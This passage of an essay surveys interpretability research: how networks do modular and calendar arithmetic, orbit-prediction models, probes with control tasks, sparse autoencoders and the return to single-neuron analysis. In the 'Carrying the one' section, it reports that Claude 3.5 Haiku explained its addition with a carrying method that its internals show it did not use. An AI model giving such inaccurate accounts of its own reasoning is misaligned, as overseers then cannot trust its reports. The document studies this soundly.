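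Zhong and colleagues found that a slightly different network used another method, the *pizza*. It starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 this is (−0.75, −0.43), which is inside the circle on the straight line from 1 to 7. The halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 2, such as 9 and 5 or 11 and 3, is also on that line. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network gets the answer by finding which line the point is on. The method's name comes from the areas around the lines, which look like slices of pizza.

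The pizza method has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The halfway point between 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 1 and 7, even though the two pairs have different sums. Since every line passes through the centre, this point gives no information about the answer.

The weakness shows up in the scores that a network gives to possible answers before it picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a possible answer c are

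Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The table gives the score of the right answer for four pairs that add up to 2 on the ordinary clock.

| Pair | Hours apart | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on a circle, but many pairs are close to it. The pizza network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent with three.

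Both networks put numbers on circles, so finding the circles isn't enough to show which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore checked whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. It did in one network but mostly didn't in the other. They also tested both formulas on the pizza network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75 percent. Without the pizza formula for comparison, researchers might have accepted the clock formula as a fairly good description of this network.

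The networks learned different methods because Zhong and colleagues built them differently. The clock method requires multiplying one input by another, which a network can do with *attention*, a mechanism that lets one part of the input control how much another part counts. The pizza network's attention was fixed, so it had to use a method without that multiplication. Some networks learned neither method, and a few didn't arrange the numbers in circles.

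These networks are a real case of Quine's puzzle. The two methods are extensionally equivalent in their final answers, but there is a fact about which method each network uses. Zhong and colleagues could establish it only because they had two precise hypotheses and complete access to the networks. Linguists don't have that access to speakers.

The answer also depends on how much detail we ask for. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Similarly, a group of neurons in one pizza network responds to numbers about four apart. Other groups respond at different spacings,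 and together they single out the answer. Neither network is a table of 3,481 answers at either level of description, but if the paper is right, they follow the same rule at the general level and different rules at the more detailed one.

### Six months after August

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that they too represent numbers with the repeating waves that place points on circles. Months and weekdays also form circles in their activations. So a model might answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six places around the circle of months.

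Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, uses ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60 percent of cases, the model then gave the sum they predicted, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. This is strong evidence against the circle of months, because 14 and 2 are the same place on that circle, so a model that only moved around it couldn't have produced 14.

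The experiment also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. When it gave the wrong answer to questions like "What month is twenty months after October?", its internal state often contained the right sum, which is 30 for this example. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one part of one layer, do much of the adding. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 percent. The same neurons help the model add months, weekdays and hours. For addition, they come close to the shared mechanism that Davies required for tacit knowledge. The model seems to have no separate mechanism for adding months. It contains a circle of months that matches the rule a mathematician would write for the calendar, but it doesn't use that circle for the addition.

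Llama also adds differently from the method taught in schools, using several circles at once, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. For 18 + 4, the circle with ten positions gives 2, the last digit of 22, and the circle with two positions shows that the answer is even. The larger circles help determine the answer's size. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to calling such an arrangement "the addition circuit", because the phrase suggests one self-contained mechanism where there are several interacting ones. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in detail and warn that others may work differently.

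### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces two main paths that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum. The other works out the last digit exactly, from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the results. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer has to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

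When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the correct method taught in schools, and it fits every sum the model gets right. But the researchers found no sign that the model had carried anything.

So the rule in Claude's explanation doesn't guide how it adds. Chomsky's native speaker, by contrast, is thought to follow rules she can't state. Claude is more like the grown Dane who can still recite Jespersen's grammar but no longer uses it, though the Dane did once use it. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by getting better at predicting the answers to sums. Nothing in that training would have made the explanation match the method.

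The mismatch concerns an answer the model gave immediately. If a model writes out its working first, it can use what it has written, so the carried 1 on the page may help cause the answer. Researchers would have to check this in each case, for example by changing the written 1 to a 2 and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that applies to everything with mass. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

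Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of positions from imaginary solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions in systems it hadn't seen. This supports the prediction claim, but a network could predict this well using Kepler's ellipses or something stranger.

Vafa and colleagues gave the network a new task and a few examples. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner's guesses about new cases show what it assumes. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs only a few measurements to work out the force along the rest of an orbit. If the network had learned the law, it should be able to do the same after a little further training, known as *fine-tuning*.

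The researchers fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. Newton's law and two of the five are

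- Newton: F ∝ m₁m₂/r²
- Second sample: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- Fourth sample: F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between the bodies. The formula for the second sample leaves out the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the right information.

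That comparison isn't quite fair to the network, which received only positions. A planet's path shows how strongly it accelerates, but the force also depends on the planet's mass, and planets are so light compared with their stars that their paths reveal almost nothing about their masses. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by giving the network two known forces from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was wrong too. The problem doesn't affect their experiment on our own solar system, where they rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered.

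They ran a smaller test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their guesses for the other positions were poor, which is another example of systems failing to apply a rule they can probably state, in this case Newton's law. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

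### Did the test damage the network?

Critics have offered two explanations for the network's failure that don't imply that networks in general can't learn Newton's law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this imperfectly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates off the trained network's symbols, they could account for only 86 percent of the variation. A network that represents positions with this much distortion can't calculate distances accurately, so it can hardly calculate a force that depends on the square of the distance.

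They then trained networks on the coordinates themselves. A network that could look back at 100 earlier positions contained very accurate information about the shape of the ellipse, and less accurate information about the force. The reverse was true of a network that could see only the last two positions. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better predictions over long periods, so choosing the network that predicted best would have meant choosing the one with less accurate information about the force.

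This is interesting evidence, but it doesn't show that the second network calculates with forces. Suppose that a planet moves in a circle and its horizontal position at three moments, 0.2 units of time apart, is 1.000, 0.980 and 0.921. We can estimate its horizontal acceleration at the middle moment from these numbers alone:

(0.921 − 2 × 0.980 + 1.000) / 0.2² ≈ −0.98

The true value is also about −0.98. Anyone who has the last two positions and a good prediction of the next one can therefore work out the direction and approximate size of the force with simple arithmetic. A network that holds those three positions contains information about the force even if it never uses a force to make its prediction.

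Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a simple formula to estimate the force from its activations. Their estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. When they fine-tuned the network as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation fell to 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance but not about mass.

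They suggest that the examples were too uniform, because the star always had the same mass. This could explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star, but not the strange formulas, since Vafa and colleagues derived those from thousands of systems with different stars. The correlation of 0.91 may also be slightly inflated, because Internò and colleagues used the same 50 test sets to choose which layer of the network to read. The formula they recovered adds a 1/r² term to a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

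Still, the fall from 0.91 to 0.05 is a serious problem for the fine-tuning test. Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have had knowledge that it lacked. Internò and colleagues examined networks that had failed to learn to predict simulated supernovas, and could extract almost no information about the explosion's energy from them. After fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71, apparently because fine-tuning had taught the network something new. Success on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a network had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

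Vafa and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued, it seems rightly, that researchers may be able to read many different descriptions of a situation from the same network, and that reading one of them doesn't show which the network uses. One group tested whether information about the force was present in the network, and the other tested whether the network would use it for a new purpose. Yetman's first two conditions for representation separate information from use in the same way. So far, the unchanged network seems to meet the first condition for force, at least approximately, but neither experiment has shown that it meets the second.

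Newer orbit networks have not overturned the original result. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) gave several networks 25 known forces per orbit and scored how closely the direction of their predicted forces matched the true direction, with 1 being perfect. A plain network like the original averaged 0.34. Another, which tracked each planet's position relative to its star and had extra training on how its activations should change over time, averaged 0.54. Each network was trained only once. The tests also used fine-tuning again, so the objection from Internò and colleagues applies here too.

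### What training to predict rewards

A network may never learn distinctions that don't improve its predictions during training. Networks trained on Othello moves, like the one Yetman discusses, are an example. They almost always suggest legal moves, but this doesn't show that they keep track of the whole board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong. Yet the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently exactly the same as on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to find the legal moves, which was all its original training required.

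They found the same tendency when they assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if both allowed the same moves. A person who knew the rules of Othello but had never needed to count the pieces might also pay more attention to the possible moves than to the rest of the board. But unlike the networks, she could presumably look again when the task changed.

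Better prediction also does not always bring a network closer to the laws behind the data. One law governing orbits is that a planet's angular momentum stays constant. This is the product of its mass, its distance from the star and its speed at right angles to the line between them. In the experiments by Christou and colleagues, the network that predicted positions most accurately let angular momentum drift further than a less accurate network did.

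Accurate prediction of new cases rules out a plain look-up table and some other methods too. A network that had information about only the shape of a planet's path, and not the planet's speed, couldn't predict where the planet would be next week. The more varied the new cases are, the fewer methods could succeed in all of them. But several methods usually remain, as they did for addition on a clock, and the network may not use the rule that a scientist would write down.

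Even an accurate inner model may not explain a network's behaviour. Researchers trained language models on taxi routes in Manhattan and found that the routes got much worse when they forced the taxi away from its destination three quarters of the time. This suggested that the models had no reliable map. But *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that one such model, trained on random journeys, contains a highly accurate map of the streets, and that its representation of the current intersection favours turns that are legal there. To reach a destination, the model also needs some way to choose among the legal turns, and the map doesn't show what that is.

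## Are the categories found in a network its own or the method's?

Researchers found a force in a network trained on orbits and a street map in one trained on taxi rides, but they were looking for forces and streets. Stich worried that linguists would find the same features in every language because of how they chose grammars. Similarly, a researcher with a flexible enough tool might find the categories she is looking for in any network. One check is to use the same tool on a network that can't have learned the category, such as one with random weights.

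### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen category from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a network registers grammatical number (whether a noun is singular or plural). We run sentences through the network, record its activations at each noun, and label each noun as singular or plural ourselves. Real networks have thousands of activations for each word, but two are enough for an example.

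| Noun | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Our label |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard | 3 | 1 | singular |
| guards | 2 | 4 | plural |
| pass | 1 | 0 | singular |
| passes | 0 | 3 | plural |

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. Training adjusts these numbers until plural nouns get positive scores and singular nouns get negative ones. The network's own weights stay fixed. One solution is

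score = 0 × (activation 1) + 1 × (activation 2) − 2

This gives the four nouns scores of −1, 2, −2 and 1. We then test the probe on new words. If the network's activations for *drivers* are 3 and 5, the score is 3, and the probe correctly classifies the word as plural.

In practice, most words in a probe's test sentences also appear in its training sentences, so the probe can do well by recognising *guards* and remembering that it was labelled plural, even if the network has nothing that corresponds to plurals in general.

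Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 categories such as "plural noun" and "adjective". Then they created a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. *Guard* might be labelled an adverb in every sentence, for instance, and *the* a plural noun. ELMo can't have learned these random labels from English, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

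| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units, itself a small neural network, did almost as well with nonsense as with grammar. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on grammar is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

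Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe read parts of speech from it with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 96.6 percent for the second layer of ELMo. The probe's selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. If we compared only accuracy, we might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang attribute the difference in selectivity to individual words being easier to recognise in the untrained network, so the probe can rely on memory there but has to use something else in ELMo.

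Training made a clearer difference when the probe had to find which word each word depends on, as *my* depends on *pass* in *checked my pass*. Accuracy rose from 79.9 percent with the untrained network to 89.7 percent with ELMo's first layer. However, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, found that probes for sentence structure sometimes did about as well with word vectors that stay the same in every sentence as with BERT, a language model whose activations depend on context. The fixed vectors can't record the structure of any particular sentence, so a probe can evidently do fairly well using clues from single words.

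### What selectivity leaves open

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can be responsible for success with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after its probing method scored 74 percent on random labels even though its other results suggested the method was unusually selective. The objection seems right, because a probe can't learn to label *guard* an adverb unless the activations let it recognise *guard*, so its score also depends on how well the network distinguishes words.

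High selectivity doesn't identify the network's categories either. For *new plans gave hope*, the verb-object and subject-verb grammars give different counts of the multi-word units that each word completes. A network might record only whether a word comes first, second, third or fourth. If all our sentences have this form, we can train one probe on each set of counts, and both will learn them perfectly. Both will do badly on the control task, because a word's position reveals little about which word it is. Both probes will therefore be highly selective, and we could report either grammar as the network's own, although the network doesn't group words at all.

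*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a network "genuinely encodes the target property". That is true only if "encodes" means "carries information about". The network in the example carries information about both trees but does not use that information.

Researchers still use the original recipe, which *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies to parts of speech. But some now design controls around the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might just detect how early a state is. One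 control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. So position can't be the whole explanation, though there could be other shortcuts that nobody thought to test.

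### Learning a dictionary

A probe can find only the categories a researcher trains it to find. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require her to name any categories in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

Researchers turned to this method because single neurons, the individual units of a network, often seemed to have no clear meaning. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the autoencoder's job as separating these patterns so that each gets its own item.

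The autoencoder takes a list of activations, h, and works in two steps:

- Encode: z = σ(W₁h + b₁)
- Decode: ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list z has one number for each dictionary item, giving how strongly the item is active. In the basic version, σ turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W₂ is an item, meaning a pattern of activations, and ĥ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild h by adding up the active items. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make the following loss as small as possible:

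Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes the total size of the active items. A larger α strengthens the penalty. Many newer autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active items, such as 32, and set the rest to zero.

For example, suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the items (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first item plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the two-item description and 0.5 for the one-item description, so training favours the one-item description.

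Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly, just as equivalent grammars fit the same sentences, so the penalty determines which one the autoencoder learns. Researchers chose the penalty because they expect only a few of a network's concepts to be relevant at any moment. If that is wrong for some network, the autoencoder will still produce a sparse dictionary of it.

### Dictionaries of random networks

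A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of items, too many to label by hand. Researchers usually give a language model passages in which an item is active and have it write a description. They then test whether a model given only the description can predict where the item is active. A high score is supposed to mean that the item is interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and then trained autoencoders on the result. In a control, they kept the trained weights but represented each word with new random numbers every time it appeared.

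Items from the random networks often scored similarly to items from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell nearly to chance only in the control with inconsistent words. A researcher who relied on these scores could therefore report thousands of interpretable categories in an untrained network.

The likely explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, because most words are absent from most sentences. A random network jumbles its input but treats the same word consistently, so an autoencoder can still find an item for *guard*. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks might also make their inputs sparser, and leave open which effect matters more.

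A random network does respond to *guard* in its own way, so an item for *guard* in that network isn't exactly a mistake. But the item reflects the text, and we can't learn from it what training added. To detect what training added, Heap and colleagues measured how widely an item's activity was spread across different words. An item that responds to one word has a spread of 0 bits, and an item that responds equally to eight words has a spread of 3 bits. The spread stayed low in random networks but grew in the later layers of trained networks, as we would expect if those layers dealt with more abstract categories.

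So the trained networks' dictionaries do contain something extra, and Heap and colleagues do not deny this. They also mention a study in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. They object to using the description scores alone as evidence that an item is a category the network learned.

### Different runs, different items

The linguists in Stich's story copy one another, but researchers can train several autoencoders independently on the same network, changing only the random numbers each one starts from. If the resulting dictionaries list the network's own categories, they should match.

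Dictionaries trained on the same data agreed much less than many researchers had hoped. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched each item in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if the two were similar enough. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 items shared 30 percent of their items. For a small Pythia model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 items shared 42 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35 percent of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

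Many of these unmatched items were not obviously meaningless. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest item in another dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other dictionary would not have found the item for country names.

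Paulo and Belrose also came across a case where dictionaries for different layers probably agreed partly because they shared a starting point. Another team had successfully matched items between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using dictionaries from a public collection. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random numbers.

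The amount of disagreement depends on the design. Autoencoders with a penalty on the size of active items agreed with each other more than those that keep a fixed number of items active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90 percent agreement between smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

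Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly defend the view that the categories are the network's own. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each dictionary item was to reappear in another training run. The average was about 75 percent, but few items were close to it. Many appeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The rare items mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected how well the network predicted text, while removing a quarter as many stable items worsened its predictions much more.

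Taken together, the unstable items also covered roughly the same region of the possible activations in every run. Two surveyors might likewise describe the same field using entirely different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and northwest. Similarly, the network may have a real region of related activations without dividing it into the items found in any particular run.

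This makes the disagreement less alarming and gives researchers a reason to prefer stable items. But stability alone doesn't show that an item belongs to the network rather than the method, because an item for *guard* might also reappear in every dictionary of a random network. Removing stable items makes the network worse at its job, which is better evidence.

Another difficulty is that linear probes and autoencoders both assume that a direction in the activations corresponds to one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt deliberately searched for such a direction, so it may be unlike the ones the model normally uses. But the result shows that we can't assume a direction has the same meaning at every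 strength.

### Do different networks share categories?

If two dictionaries of one network can differ this much, it is hard to tell whether two networks share categories. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing activations without dividing them into items. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this approach to argue for the *platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

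Huh and colleagues compared which things vision models and language models represent as similar. Suppose we give 1,000 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, we find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and we do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that match. They found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but even the highest scores were only around 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this was a strong or a weak resemblance.

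Two unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of their neighbours in this example (10 out of 999), so a score of 0.16 would be far above chance. But such scores are easy to inflate. If a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and reports the best match, deeper networks will tend to score higher because there are more pairs of layers to choose from (900 for two 30-layer networks).

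Other measures of similarity can fail completely, such as how well weighted sums of one network's activations reproduce another's. If the first network has 4,096 activations and the researcher uses only 1,000 sentences, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the second network's activations exactly, even if those activations are random numbers. She can avoid this by testing the weights on new sentences. For measures based on neighbours, she can shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers, to see how high the score gets by chance.

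Agreement that remains after these checks could still have several causes. Networks might agree because they were trained on much the same internet text. Two networks can also have similar representations but use them differently, as the clock and pizza networks do.

### Back to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Studying neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, so the units can't vary from one dictionary training run to the next.

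The network also processes each neuron separately, which it doesn't do for arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −2, and each turns negative numbers into zero. Their outputs are 3 and 0. If we mix the inputs first, taking their sum (1) and difference (5), both pass through unchanged because neither is negative. Undoing the mixing then gives 3 and −2, so mixing has changed what the network computes. By contrast, the layers of a language model pass information through a shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*. We could mix those numbers and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, with little or no effect on what the network does.

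This difference helps explain why Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compressed, overlapping features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

The return to neurons got most of its publicity from Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the early examples of confusing neurons, and now thinks he and others misread them. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 had seemed interpretable. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as many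 kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they can have different functions, and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves have one main function and about 7 percent have two related ones. He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons whose functions expand to related cases during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and eventually *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*.

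The trouble with this explanation is that it could fit almost anything. The final neuron responds to *iy* and to *do it yourself*, which someone who hadn't watched it develop might reasonably call unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape shared by both. That may well be right, but any two things have something in common, so a determined interpreter can usually find a single function for a neuron. The V-shape idea would be much more convincing if V shapes without a cat or car also activated the neuron.

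Cammarata admits that the 90 percent depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations to include. A project he started in 2023 found that only 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models differ and the tools have improved greatly, but the gap suggests that such figures depend heavily on the method. *Media Monitor* also mentions two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01 percent. *NeuronScope* (2026), published in January, still described neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread.

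*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, provides stronger evidence. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then tested the descriptions. A second model used them to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages, and even a vague description like "ships" would distinguish a passage about the Titanic from most text. But the descriptions also made it possible to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion pieces of ordinary text. It is hard to see how a description could do that if it merely fitted the examples.

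They also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the tested neuron activations for each word raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons could be as sparse as the items in an autoencoder's dictionary, which removes one of the main reasons for learning a dictionary. But a sparse description isn't necessarily simple. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each word to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

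### The two ends of a neuron

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that a neuron's apparent category can depend on whether we examine what makes it fire or what it adds to the model's output. Earlier researchers mostly looked at the first, but Shone and Dunlap looked at the second. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce *John*.

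In the cases the study sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. The study also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. It tested these ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so the evidence doesn't rest only on how well a description fits.

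The neuron for *John* helps separate what a researcher decides from what she discovers. She can't choose whether it is a separate unit, because the network computes its activation separately. But she can describe it as a mixture of computing and religion or as a neuron for a name, and both descriptions fit the cases in which it fires. The second seems better because it also accounts for what the neuron does after it fires. Choosing a description this way is close to the behavioural test that Quine wanted for subjects and predicates.

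A category can also belong to a network without having a neuron of its own. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People define "harmful text" for their own purposes, and a trained classifier can combine many of the network's activations to match their definition. The classifier can therefore be useful for catching harmful text even if the network's own categories divide text differently.

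## Does changing an internal state show what it represents?

A classifier that reads a network's activations, called a probe, can detect harmful text even if the network never uses that information. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and check whether its output changes as they predicted. Suppose a probe reads *guards* as plural, and the network then predicts *are*. We can alter the activations until the probe reads them as singular. If the network now predicts *is*, the altered activations apparently help determine the verb. If it still predicts *are*, the probe may have been reading something that the network doesn't use.

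Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used both methods on networks that recognise images. They drew 18 kinds of image by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline, and found that simple probes could read these features from the networks. Then they removed one feature at a time. If a network relies on the feature "horizontal", removing it should reduce accuracy on horizontal images to chance and leave accuracy on other images unchanged. The networks failed this test. But they removed only the most prominent direction carrying each feature, so the networks may have failed because the same information remained elsewhere.

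### The Othello network

The best-known successful edits come from the Othello network that Yetman discusses. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. This can happen to the same disc many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black.

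Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or C5. They did not give the network the board or the rules. After training, 0.01 percent of its top-ranked moves were illegal, compared with 93 percent before.

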